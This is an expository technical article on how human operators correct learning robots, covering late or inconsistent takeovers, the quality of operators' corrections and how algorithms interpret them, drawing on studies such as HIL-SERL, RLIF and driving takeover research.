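# Imperfect human correctors in robot learning: late takeovers, inconsistent corrections and operator fatigue

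## How people correct a learning robot

In learning from human corrections, a robot practises a task while a person watches and takes control when something goes wrong. The person's movements and the moments when they step in become training data. Researchers have used this approach to teach robot arms to assemble computer parts, small mobile robots to follow a walking person, and cars to weave between obstacles.

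Human correction grew out of the weaknesses of two other training methods. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a robot to copy recorded human actions, so that it learns to predict from a camera image the movement a human made at that moment. The robot does well near the recorded examples, but a small error can take it into a situation that no recording covers, where its next error is likely to be larger, and the errors compound. Reinforcement learning improves behaviour by trial and error against a numerical score. It can in principle recover from its own mistakes, but a physical arm that starts from nothing may need an impractical number of attempts. A person watching the robot can supply examples where it goes wrong and rescue attempts that would otherwise teach it very little.

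The operator is the person who corrects the robot. A takeover occurs when the operator takes control from the robot, and a correction is the sequence of actions the operator performs before handing control back. Most of the research literature calls both an "intervention", which hides the important difference between when a person steps in and what they do next.

### One training session

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests a system called HIL-SERL on several tasks, including one in which a robot arm learns to push a memory module into its slot on a computer motherboard. Before the arm starts learning, the operator steers it through successes and failures, and the researchers train a classifier, a small image-recognition model, to tell a seated module from an unseated one. The operator then records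 a modest number of complete demonstrations.

Training begins with the arm above the slot, holding the module. A policy, which is a learned rule, maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. It receives the camera images and the gripper's position and returns a small movement, such as down and slightly to the left. The arm moves, the cameras deliver new images, and the cycle repeats. The operator sits beside the arm with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that turns hand pushes into gripper movements.

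Suppose one end of the module catches on the rim of the slot and the module starts to tilt in the gripper. The operator pushes the knob, and their commands replace the policy's. The operator lifts the module, straightens it and brings it down again over the opening, then lets go. The policy carries on from wherever the operator left the arm. If the module keeps catching, the operator can take over several times in one attempt. The attempt ends when the classifier detects a seated module or time runs out. The operator or a scripted motion then resets the scene, and the next attempt starts from a slightly different position.

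While the arm moves, a second program trains the policy on everything recorded so far and keeps sending new versions to the robot. The robot's behavior therefore changes during a session, and so does the operator's job. Early on the operator steers a great deal, but later they mostly watch for rare failures. People in such jobs tend to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Psychologists also use the term workload for the mental and physical effort a task demands, which people often rate for themselves on a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX.

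The equipment operators use and what they can see vary between studies. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, gave the operator a device whose joints move in step with the robot's, and a foot pedal to signal the takeover. In a driving experiment by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, the human took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had people supervise a simulated arm through two rendered camera views, one of the whole scene and one close to the gripper, and removed control over rotation to make timely and consistent corrections easier. The operator and the policy seldom have the same information. A person in the room sees the whole table, whereas the policy may receive only a cropped image from the robot's wrist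 camera, so a sensible correction can depend on something the policy cannot observe.

Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the person in this loop with two separate functions. A gating function g gives the probability that the operator is in control at a given moment, and a human policy π_h gives the actions the operator then takes. With π for the robot's policy, s for the state (the situation as described to the algorithm) and a for an action, the behaviour of the arm during training is a mixture of the two:

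π′(a | s) = g · π_h(a | s) + (1 − g) · π(a | s)

The function g covers when people step in, and π_h covers how well they correct. Both may depend on the recent past as well as the present state. This seems right for people, since an operator who has just watched the arm miss the slot twice will probably treat a third approach differently.

### What the algorithm works with

In the memory-module task, the classifier gives the robot a reward of one when the module is seated and zero at every other step. This reward is sparse, meaning it arrives only on completion, so a near miss gets the same zero as a movement in the wrong direction. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one, so a policy that seats the module in fewer steps scores higher.

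With so little feedback, the algorithm needs a way to judge the intermediate steps. Many systems therefore train a critic, or Q-function, written Q(s, a), which learns to estimate the discounted future reward that follows action a in state s. A good critic gives a high value for lowering a module that is straight above its slot and a low value for lowering a tilted one. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

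The critic learns by bootstrapping, which means updating its estimate for one step from its own estimate for the next step. If r is the reward for the current step, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the policy would choose there, the training target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Once the critic has a high value for the final push, it learns a slightly discounted version of that value for the step before it, then for the step before that, back to the start of the attempt. A single reward at the end can therefore guide the first movement. Errors spread the same way. If the critic overestimates the value of one state, it also raises the value of the actions that lead there, even if those actions are poor.

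An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It learns from past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) stored in a replay buffer, so an operator's rescue in the first minutes of a session can still shape the policy much later. Some systems, such as the one in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), also keep the operator's steps in a separate buffer and draw equally from both. Because human actions are scarce, equal sampling gives each one more weight than its share of the recorded time would.

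In all the sessions described so far, the person decides when to take control, which is called human-gated control. In robot-gated control, the robot decides. It might run several separately trained copies of its policy and stop to ask for help when they disagree about where the slot is. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one robot-gated method that requests help in unfamiliar states and in risky ones, where the estimated chance of completing the task is low. Robot-gated control frees the operator from watching constantly, but it depends on the robot detecting when it is in trouble. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) chose human-gated control in *Robot Learning on the Job* for a similar reason. They wanted every task to end in success while the policy was still unreliable.

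### Copying the correction or learning from the takeover

An algorithm can use the operator's help in two different ways. The older one is to imitate the correction. In HG-DAgger, the method of Kelly and colleagues, the algorithm stores only the steps during which the human has control and applies behaviour cloning to them. The takeover serves to give control to a competent operator, and the algorithm does not store what the robot did beforehand.

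The alternative is to learn from the decision to take over itself. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. Imitating the driver would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, when it should avoid the situation entirely. *RLIF* therefore gives a reward of minus one to the step that leads into a takeover and zero to all others, and uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that makes takeovers rare. This can work even if the driver brakes badly, as long as the timing of the takeovers indicates which situations the car should avoid.

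Much recent work combines copying the operator's corrections with penalising the actions the operator overrode. Peng and colleagues clone the operator's actions and also train the critic to rate them above the overridden ones. In the memory-module system, Luo and colleagues give the critic the corrections as ordinary experience and let the task reward determine their value, which assumes less about the corrections than either copying or penalising would.

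### Four inferences from a single takeover

These designs rely on four inferences about the operator, though few algorithms depend equally on all of them. Their designers generally know that these inferences are simplifications. Each is reasonable for an attentive, skilled person who steps in only to prevent a failure.

**The robot's actions just before the takeover were bad.** The penalty of minus one described above applies to a single step. Liu and colleagues extend the idea to a stretch of robot actions before the takeover, giving them less weight in training. They regard these actions as low quality because the person evidently thought the robot was about to fail. This pre-takeover window has a fixed length, so the algorithm marks the same number of steps as bad whatever happened during them.

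A takeover does not always mean the robot was making a mistake, because many tasks have more than one good solution. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the example of grasping an object from its left or right side, and they note that supervisors do not observe the full policy. An operator who would grasp from the right may see the arm swing left, think it is making a mistake, and take over. Training then pushes the policy away from a sound approach, and the recorded data contain no sign that the operator merely had a different plan.

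Some methods for learning from corrections assume that the operator's actions are good. Peng and colleagues state that human actions can be assumed optimal and that the robot should reproduce them in the same state. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) makes a similar assumption mathematically by assigning a cost of zero to states in which the expert has control. Behaviour cloning on corrections needs an assumption like this because it copies whatever actions it receives.

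Operators work through a knob or a remote device, often with a limited view, which makes fine work harder. Someone who knows where the module should go may still overshoot, knock it against the rim, back off and try again before it drops in. This is a suboptimal correction, one that reaches the goal more slowly or less reliably than the best available actions, and a robot trained by cloning learns to copy the knock as well as the recovery. Zhao and colleagues model the operator as a probability distribution over actions, on the grounds that people cannot reproduce continuous movements exactly. The spread of the distribution may differ from state to state, wide where the task demands precision and narrow where almost anyone would make the same move. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, also treats corrections as a mixture of good and poor actions.

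Some methods assume that people take over when the robot needs help. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) argues that people tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a narrow passage in the task such as the mouth of a slot, and hand back control once the robot is through. If so, the takeover shows where the bottleneck is. The penalty scheme of Luo, Dong and colleagues doesn't require skilful corrections, but it does require that the operator be more likely to step in when the policy chooses a bad action.

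Real operators take over late, and the time between the robot's first consequential error and the takeover is called the takeover delay. An ordinary lapse, such as a glance at the wrong camera view, is enough to cause one. Even an attentive operator sometimes has little chance of avoiding it, because many current policies issue a short sequence of actions at a time. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) notes that the arm may already have carried out part of an unsuitable motion before its consequences become visible. Delay can also put the real mistake outside the pre-takeover window. If the arm gripped the module crookedly at the start and the operator reacted only when it jammed, the steps inside the window may be a reasonable attempt to cope with the bad grip, but they are still penalized. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their method does not suit domains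 where the human cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from Interventions* that non-intervention is feedback too. If a competent person watched the robot and left it alone, its behaviour was presumably good enough. The idea is attractive because the robot usually spends far more time under its own control than under the operator's, so an algorithm that ignores the steps where the robot acts on its own discards most of the session. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, likewise use both the presence and the absence of a takeover as evidence about the robot's state and its chosen action.

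Operators may also hold back because the researchers asked them to. Zhao and colleagues instructed their operators not to step in when the arm first strays badly, for example by wandering off in a direction unrelated to the goal, but to let the robot explore until time runs out. The operator should take over earlier in the next attempt only after the robot has strayed twice in the same place. This is sensible because a policy that a person rescues at every slip may come to rely on the help. But the operator then does nothing during behaviour they can plainly see is wrong, and an algorithm that scores every step without a takeover as acceptable would reinforce that behaviour.

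## When operators take over: late, early and inconsistent timing

Operators sometimes take over late because they were told to hold back. Late takeovers also have other causes, and several can add up in one event. If the arm grips the memory module crookedly, for example, the operator has to notice the tilt, consider whether the arm can recover, decide that it won't and push the knob.

### The parts of a takeover delay

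*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's takeover into stages. The driver perceives a signal, interprets it, chooses a response, moves hands and feet back to the controls, and steers or brakes. The operator of a learning robot goes through similar stages, but often the only signal is the robot's behaviour.

Noticing an error therefore takes up more of the delay. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* points out that some small errors become apparent only after they accumulate, as when a vehicle drifts gradually from its path. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* proposes an extended-reality display that shows the robot's planned motion in the real workspace, so that the operator can step in before the arm makes a bad move. Sometimes the operator's view is blocked. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues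 (2026) trained a real arm to plug in a USB connector, using several methods that included the scheme that penalises the step before each takeover. That scheme performed poorly, and they think this was probably because obstructed views and the precision of the task made the takeovers late or inaccurate.

Once the error is visible, the operator needs time to react. Liu and colleagues observed an average reaction time of 2 seconds in their own operator. Their robot carries out roughly 15 actions in that time, so they set the pre-takeover window to 15 actions. The 2-second figure comes from very little data. A single operator supervised each task, and the researchers warn that their results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk. The 15-action window also depends on how often the robot acts, which here is about seven or eight times a second. A robot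 that acted 30 times a second would carry out 60 actions in the same 2 seconds.

Some of the delay also comes from taking hold of the controls. An operator with a hand already on a SpaceMouse can take over almost at once, because the knob commands small movements relative to the gripper's current position. Taking over quickly is harder with a device built like the robot's arm. If its joints don't match the robot's at takeover, either the robot jumps to the device's posture or the operator has to line the two up first. *ROVE* cites earlier work on robot hands in which such a mismatch caused abrupt jumps in posture and worse performance afterwards. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoided the problem on their two-armed robot by making the operator's arms mirror the robot's while it acted by itself.

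Finally, operators sometimes wait before taking over. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, supervisors watched a simulated car in a simple two-dimensional traffic environment, and unplanned delays arose. Several times the supervisor did not react in time. In other cases the supervisor could see the car slowly making a mistake and may have waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

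The same paper describes the waiting with a threshold. The operator keeps a running sum of the robot's errors over the last w steps and takes over when

c*(s, a) summed over the last w steps > α

where c* is the operator's private sense of how bad each action was and α is how much error they will put up with. A serious error can exceed α in one step. An attentive operator has a low α, and a distracted or trusting one has a high α. The researchers raised their target for α as the policy improved, on the reasoning that people come to trust a better robot to fix its own small mistakes. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of the experiment's design and nobody measured the growth of trust. If it is right, a figure for the average delay from the first half hour of training will be too short for the last.

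They also asked supervisors to grade each delay afterwards, since people are poor at giving exact numbers. Grade 1 means the robot had made only a minor mistake. At grade 2 it had, for example, made a mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps, and at grade 3 it would have failed without immediate help. Grade 4 means it had already crashed or the operator could no longer save it. These grades have an advantage over seconds because they measure lateness by its consequences. A two-second delay matters little while an arm crosses empty space but a great deal when the module is a centimetre from the rim.

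### Comparison with drivers

Many more measurements come from automated driving, where a person may have to take back control from a car that drives itself part of the time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues gathered 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time in these studies runs from a takeover request (an alarm from the car) or a critical event on the road until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The mean of 520 reported averages was 2.72 seconds, and individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

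Some of this variation comes from comparing different experiments, so the researchers also looked at pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition compared | Difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Driver holding a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
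| Hands-free visual side task, against no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Sound or vibration alarm, against a visual-only one | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Any alarm, against none | 0.58 s faster |
| Driver able to anticipate the alarm | 0.54 s faster |

The rows on closed eyes, anticipation and alarm type are each based on five or fewer studies. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, examines the side tasks more closely and sorts them by visual, auditory, motor and mental demands.

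The first row is the most interesting for robot learning. Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. In one experiment people braked 0.87 seconds after a salient red stop sign appeared, and in another they took 19.8 seconds on average when the car gave them a 60-second countdown. The longer average doesn't mean those drivers were slow to react. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues conclude that future research should separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. The same distinction applies to an operator who sees the robot arm struggling and lets it continue.

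The 2 seconds of Liu and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 2.72 seconds for drivers, or with the 2.14 seconds for drivers in partially automated cars, because the times are measured from different events. Drivers in partially automated cars are supposed to watch the road the whole time, so their job is closer to the robot operator's. The meta-analysis includes only mandatory takeovers. In most of its conditions an alarm tells the driver to take over, so only the response is measured. In the few conditions without an alarm, the driver still faced a defined critical event that the experimenters had set up. An operator supervising a learning robot has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is a problem, and decide whether it is worth a takeover. But the operator usually has a hand on the controls already, while the driver has to move hands and feet back to the wheel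 and pedals.

So a robotics team can't use the driving figures to decide how long its window should be, but they give some idea of how delays behave. Response times have a long tail of slow responses, and conditions with longer average times also tended to have a wider spread (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82). If the same is true of people watching robots, tasks in which errors develop slowly will produce later takeovers with less regular timing. Average response times also exclude cases in which the person never took over.

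### Takeovers after stalled progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues directly studied what prompts a takeover when there is no alarm. They recorded eight people familiar with remote control of robots as they supervised a simulated arm while it learned. Each person supervised three tasks, which gave 24 training runs, about 2,000 attempts and about 200,000 transitions. The arm learned with the same algorithm as the memory-module system, and they fixed its starting position and the goal in each task to speed up learning.

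Because the tasks were simulated, the researchers could train a separate, highly capable reference policy for each one and keep its value function, V*(s). This estimates the discounted reward that follows from state s if the robot acts as well as the reference policy. With a sparse reward, V* is roughly γᵈ, where d is the number of steps that the best behaviour would still need. A state close to success has a value near one. Progress over the last k steps is the change in this value:

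V*(s at time t) − V*(s at time t − k)

For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that is 100 good steps from finishing has a V* of about 0.37. After ten useful steps, it is 90 steps away and V* is about 0.40, so progress is 0.04. If it spends those ten steps nudging the module against the rim, it is still 100 steps away and progress is zero. If it knocks the module loose and now needs 120 steps, V* falls to 0.30 and progress is −0.07.

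Most earlier models of operators assume that people react to a bad action in the present state. If they do, the robot's action should look worse when people intervene than at other times. The researchers divided the value of the robot's action by V*, the value of the best action in the same state, and found nearly the same ratio whether or not people intervened. However, V* had levelled off or dropped before takeovers, and progress was lower before a takeover than elsewhere for every participant and every task.

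This fits the example of the jammed module. Each push against the rim is only a little worse than the best available action, and no single push would make anyone reach for the knob, but ten in a row would. Teegavarapu and colleagues connect this pattern to research on parents, who appear to step in based on how a child has been coping over time.

Late reactions could also explain part of the result. If an operator reacts to one bad action but takes over, say, two seconds late, the value has already dropped and the current action may look perfectly reasonable. The record would then look much like the one the researchers found. This explains plateaus less well than drops, since a plateau may contain no single bad action to react to. Both explanations seem likely to apply, and the published analysis does not separate them.

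The researchers then turned the finding into a rule that predicts an intervention with one probability when recent progress is below a threshold and another when it is above. On held-out data, the rule identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action and 8% for random guessing at the true intervention rate. However, only 17.5% of the interventions predicted by the progress rule were real, against 11% for the action-based rule and 8% for random guessing. Stalled progress therefore roughly doubles the chance that a person is intervening, but most stalls still pass without an intervention. The researchers also say they tuned the rule on held-out data, so its margin over the alternatives may be slightly overstated.

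Some of the imprecision could come from the measure. With the same discount factor, ten good steps raise V* by 0.04 when the arm is 100 steps from finishing and by 0.09 when it is 20 steps away. A single threshold for the whole attempt therefore treats early progress as weaker than equally good progress near the end, and people probably don't see it that way. V* also measures progress along the reference policy's route, so an operator with a different route in mind may think the arm has stalled while V* is rising.

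A more basic reservation is that the study's protocol had participants intervene when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. People who have learned to watch for insufficient progress will tend to step in when they see it. The comparison with single actions is still informative, because participants could have judged progress from one bad move at a time. But a group told to prevent damage, for instance, might have shown a different pattern.

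### Stepping in too early, or not at all

People also take over when the robot would have managed without help, and experience seems to affect how often they do. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. The researchers classed eleven as novices, eleven as having some knowledge of robotics and five as experienced, based on the participants' own accounts of their background. The robot was not learning, but its supervisors faced the same decision about when to step in. Each person watched four missions on a screen with a map and camera feeds, and could help the robot once per mission by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to.

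The researchers had recorded the robot's run in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they stepped in. Each mission contained a planned failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel. The baseline for a well-timed intervention was 10 seconds after the robot got stuck.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both other groups, and their timing varied less. They described responding to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping or facing a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot time to recover. One with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes solved the problem in that time. Even the patient participants weren't sure they had waited long enough. One experienced participant thought afterwards that the robot would probably have returned to the efficient route without help.

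Experience affected timing less than the situation did. By the study's own measure of effect size, differences between the four missions accounted for about three times as much of the variation in timing as differences between the groups. The statistics should be read with some caution, because the degrees of freedom imply that the analysis counted each person's four missions as independent observations, which tends to make group differences look more certain than they are. There were also only five experienced people, all that the researchers could find for a specialised simulator.

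To test whether the early help was useful, the researchers ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and measured how much ground the robot covered. It covered more after help from experienced and intermediate participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. This can't be attributed to timing alone, because novices also tended to place waypoints that sent the robot on detours. Novices were no less confident than experienced participants, averaging 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8 among the 19 people who rated their confidence.

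One mission shows how an early takeover can lead to a missed one. In the third tunnel the robot did well for most of the run, but near the end it came to an intersection and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short one it had not. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this, and on average the robot did better alone than with help. The simulation stopped as soon as a person placed a waypoint, so anyone who had already stepped in over an earlier hesitation never saw this mistake. The missed corrections therefore may not all be due to inattention, although the mistake was easy to overlook because the robot showed no sign of trouble.

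The one-intervention rule probably also shaped the timing in other ways. A person with a single chance to help has a reason to save it, and an experienced person is more likely to know that worse trouble may be coming. An operator training an arm can take over many times in one attempt, so a premature takeover has little immediate downside. Waiting often helps there too. In one of Teegavarapu and colleagues' tasks, putting a pen in a bowl, the arm could often regrasp the pen after a failed try and succeed in the same attempt.

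### The same failure, marked at different moments

The tunnel study compared different people watching the same event once. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether one person's timing is consistent across repeated viewings. They collected 100 videos of π0, a general-purpose robot policy, failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene.

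For both operators, more than half of the marked moments differed by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second. The second operator was much less regular than the first, with 39% of marks differing by 20 to 50 frames (about 0.7 to 1.7 seconds) and 13% by more than 100 frames (over 3.3 seconds).

A third of a second is small next to an average reaction time of 2 seconds, and anyone's timing can be expected to vary by about that much. The large differences are more worrying. At the pace of the robot that Liu and colleagues used, 100 frames of video correspond to about 25 robot actions, so the takeover could shift by more than their whole 15-action window while the robot's behaviour stayed exactly the same. The contrast between the two operators also matters because a setting that suits one would suit the other badly. With only two people, we can't tell which is more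 typical.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give several reasons for inconsistent timing, including delayed reactions, subjective judgement and fatigue. They also note that at high control rates, a person could reasonably step in at any of many neighbouring moments. The replay test can't separate these causes, but because the video is identical each time, it does show that the variation comes from the person and not from differences between failures. A live session can't show this, because the arm never fails in exactly the same way twice.

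However, the video test doesn't capture the physical part of the delay, because operators don't have to take hold of a device or rescue an arm. Their marks also have no consequences. On a real robot, stepping in too early interrupts an attempt that might have succeeded, and stepping in too late may leave a broken part, and both risks presumably affect when people act. From the second viewing onwards, operators may also have remembered what was about to happen, which could have made their marks earlier or more consistent than those of a person who sees the failure once. It therefore isn't clear whether the test overstates or understates the inconsistency of live takeovers.

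Another limit is that every video ended in failure, so deciding to step in was never wrong. Testing for premature takeovers would require including attempts where the robot hesitated and then succeeded, and testing for missed takeovers would require letting operators decline to mark anything. The clips also do not reproduce a training session, in which the robot improves from one attempt to the next, failures become rare and the operator's attention may wane.

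## The quality and consistency of corrective actions

After the operator takes control, the outcome depends on how they move the robot. Judging a correction requires an example to compare it with, and perfect examples are not available for every rescue.

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored their eight operators' corrections against the same learned reference policies they had used to measure stalled progress.

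### Counting the steps a correction costs

Q*(s, a) is the counterpart of V* for a single action. It assumes that the robot takes action a and then behaves as the reference policy would. Like V*, it is roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps until success. A logarithm to the base γ turns this value back into a number of steps. The suboptimality score divides the steps needed after the operator's action by the steps needed after the best action, a*:

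Subopt(s, a) = log_γ Q*(s, a) / log_γ Q*(s, a*) = n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

A score of 1 is the best possible, and a score of 2 means the action doubled the time to the goal. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the reference policy could seat the jammed module in 40 steps. The best action then has a value of 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. If the operator pushes the knob too far sideways and the module slips in the gripper, the reference policy would need 60 steps. That action has a value of about 0.55 and a score of 60/40, or 1.5.

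Corrections in the study had a mean score of 3.16, worse than the 1.91 for human demonstrations and the 1.00 that the reference policy scores by construction. Corrections scored worse than demonstrations for each of the eight participants, all of whom already knew how to control a robot remotely. The gap is plausible because a person giving a demonstration starts from a familiar position with a plan in mind, whereas a person who takes over starts from a crooked grip or a half-finished movement and has to plan on the spot.

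The researchers also scored whole stretches of correction. If a stretch lasts k steps, its progress is the number of steps it removes from the remaining distance, divided by k:

Progress = (1/k) · log_γ (V*(s at the start) / V*(s at the end))

Suppose the module is 60 good steps from being in place when the operator takes over. If the operator works for 20 steps and leaves it 48 steps away, they have removed 12 steps in 20 and score 0.6. If they drop the module and leave it 75 steps away after the same 20 steps, they score −0.75.

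A score of 1 means that every step in a stretch was as good as the reference policy's. In the study, 83.0% of stretches scored below 1, including those in which the operator was only a little slow. The 30.1% that scored below zero are more serious because, by the reference policy's estimate, the robot ended up further from the goal than it was when the person took control. About 53% scored at least zero but below 1, which means the operator made some progress, or at least lost no ground, but was slower than the reference policy.

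A third comparison is between the operator's action and the robot's own in the same state. The share of corrections in which the operator's action had the higher value ranged from 51.8% for one participant, barely more than half, to 69.9% for another.

Corrections with a lower Q* than the robot's own action, a third to a half of the total, may still have been useful. Q* measures the value of an action if the reference policy takes control from the next step onwards. By that measure, a robot that pushes the module against the rim loses very little with each push, because the reference policy would lift the module straight afterwards. The real robot would probably push again, so a clumsy lift by the operator can be the better choice even if its Q* is lower than that of one more push.

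### How far to trust the reference policy

The reference policy is also learned, and its value estimates contain errors. The suboptimality score magnifies those errors near the goal. If the operator takes the best possible action with 100 steps to go and the critic rates it 0.05 too low, the score is about 1.15 instead of 1. With two steps to go, the same error gives a score of about 3.6. The operator's real slips also raise the score more near the goal. A small wrong movement that takes one step to make and one to undo gives a score of 1.02 with 100 steps to go and 2 with two steps to go.

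A mean of 3.16 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because it could come from many small slips near the goal, a few serious failures such as dropped objects, or errors in the critic. The comparison with demonstrations is more reliable because the same critic scored both. But corrections often start in states that a successful reference policy would seldom have visited, and a learned critic is usually least accurate where it has the least training data.

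The progress scores may reflect such errors. If the reference policy were optimal, each step could shorten the distance by at most one step, so no stretch could score above 1. But 17.0% of stretches scored 1 or more. Some of these may have matched the reference policy exactly, but in any that scored above 1, either the person found a faster route or the value estimates were wrong.

The reference policy's bias toward its own route, which complicates the measure of stalled progress, can also skew ratings of corrections. An operator may pick up an object perfectly well from the other side, but the critic may underrate the attempt if it was trained on few from that side.

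Finally, the simplified controls may have lowered the scores. A person who cannot turn the gripper may have to put an object down and pick it up again to fix a bad grip, and a SpaceMouse gives no sense of touch. A different device would probably have given different scores.

### Slow, wrong and conflicting actions

Corrections can score poorly for different reasons. An operator who lowers the module in small, hesitant pushes is slow, but every push goes in a useful direction. An operator who presses down on a tilted module makes failure more likely. An operator who regrasps the module from the right, when the robot has learned to hold it from the left, may be making a good correction that conflicts with the robot's strategy. A robot that learns from this correction may end up with part of each approach.

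Even successful attempts are often slow. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) recorded novices controlling a humanoid robot with hand tracking. In one attempt, the operator passed an object from one robot arm to the other and dropped it in a bin, as instructed. But both arms were stretched almost to their joint limits during the handover, and afterwards the left arm hovered aimlessly before returning to its resting position. If attempts were labelled only as successes or failures, this one would be treated as good data.

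The same researchers measured such faults without a reference policy. They calculated how often a movement came close to its limits, how jerky the motion was, how often the gripper switched between open and closed, and how much of the time the robot barely moved. They set the thresholds for each task from expert demonstrations. These measures take little compute and work on a real robot, where the true distance to the goal is unknown. But none of them would detect a smooth, decisive movement towards the wrong slot, so the researchers had to add a model that estimates progress through the task from camera images.

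Conflict is the hardest fault to measure. Teegavarapu and colleagues looked for it by comparing people's actions in about 40,000 steps with those the robot's fully trained policy would have chosen in the same states. The policy's actions generally had the higher value. Since the policy and the people both succeeded in roughly 70 to 80% of attempts, they concluded that the people were mostly following a different strategy, such as grasping from the other side.

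This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is indirect. An accurate critic would give two equally good grasps the same value, and a clumsy action would also produce a lower value. The final policy and the reference policy also share a learning algorithm, so the critic may favour the habits they have in common. A direct test would compare the routes, for example by recording which side each grasp came from and checking whether the people who chose the other side finished just as quickly.

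### Consistent actions and correct actions

Another approach is to measure how consistently people act in the same situation. Zhao and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve extended to several dimensions) to 20 human demonstrations of a robot arm hanging a Chinese knot, a decorative knotted cord, on a hook. At each point in one recorded attempt, they calculated the distribution's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the person's next movement was. Entropy was low while people picked up the knot and high in the parts that demanded precision. The researchers treat the inconsistency as a sign that the actions there are suboptimal, and their learning method relies less on the operator in those parts.

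Entropy and error are different quantities, though. For a Gaussian with the same spread σ in each of d directions, the entropy is

d · ln σ + a constant

and the average action μ does not appear in it. The average squared distance between people's actions and the best action a* is

‖μ − a*‖² + d · σ²

So entropy reflects only the second part of the error. If a misleading camera angle makes an operator push the module 4 mm too deep every time, σ is close to zero and the entropy is very low, but every action is wrong. Fitting a distribution to that operator's data would mark the spot as safe to imitate.

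High entropy can also be misleading, because good demonstrations can differ from one another. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle 10 mm to the left and half pass it 10 mm to the right. All of them avoid the obstacle, but a Gaussian fitted to them has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 mm. Its high entropy reflects two good strategies, and its most likely action, which no demonstrator took, leads straight into the obstacle.

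Precise work may also look more random than it is. Close to the hook, an operator nudges the knot left or right depending on an offset of perhaps a millimetre. If the robot's camera images don't show that offset clearly, states that needed opposite nudges look identical in the data, so sensible reactions look like noise. This seems likely to explain part of the high entropy near the hook, although the published map can't distinguish this from real fumbling.

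Some independent evidence suggests that people were inefficient at precise work. In two of the tasks that Zhao and colleagues describe as needing precision, plugging in a USB connector and closing a bin lid, the learned policy eventually took fewer steps than people had in their successful demonstrations. They also report that operators could take a long time to get the knot onto the hook, because the knot is soft and the area around the hook is small. The entropy map comes from demonstrations of a single task. Corrections start from more varied positions, so a map of them may not look the same.

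### Differences between operators

It helps to know whether operators differ in skill or in method. The clearest older data come from the robomimic benchmark, introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), which tested six learning algorithms on human recordings of varying quality. According to *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), robomimic's multi-operator recordings came from six people who controlled simulated arms remotely and fell into three groups: experienced, adequate and inexperienced. Each person contributed 50 demonstrations per task, for a total of 300. All 300 succeeded, so the groups differ only in how they succeeded, including roundabout paths and different ways of doing the same task.

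Operators can differ greatly in skill. To test how operator quality affects training, Zhao and colleagues had two operators push a T-shaped block into position. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. The robot's own attempts at this task end after 120 steps, so someone working at the unskilled operator's pace would often run out of time.

Equally able people can produce data that does not mix well. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022) gives the example of two demonstrators who each pick up a round nut and fit it onto a peg, but approach, grasp and insert it in very different ways. Retraining an existing policy on the new data made the policy worse. The paper also cites earlier findings that a policy trained on one person's demonstrations can often beat one trained on the same amount of data from several people.

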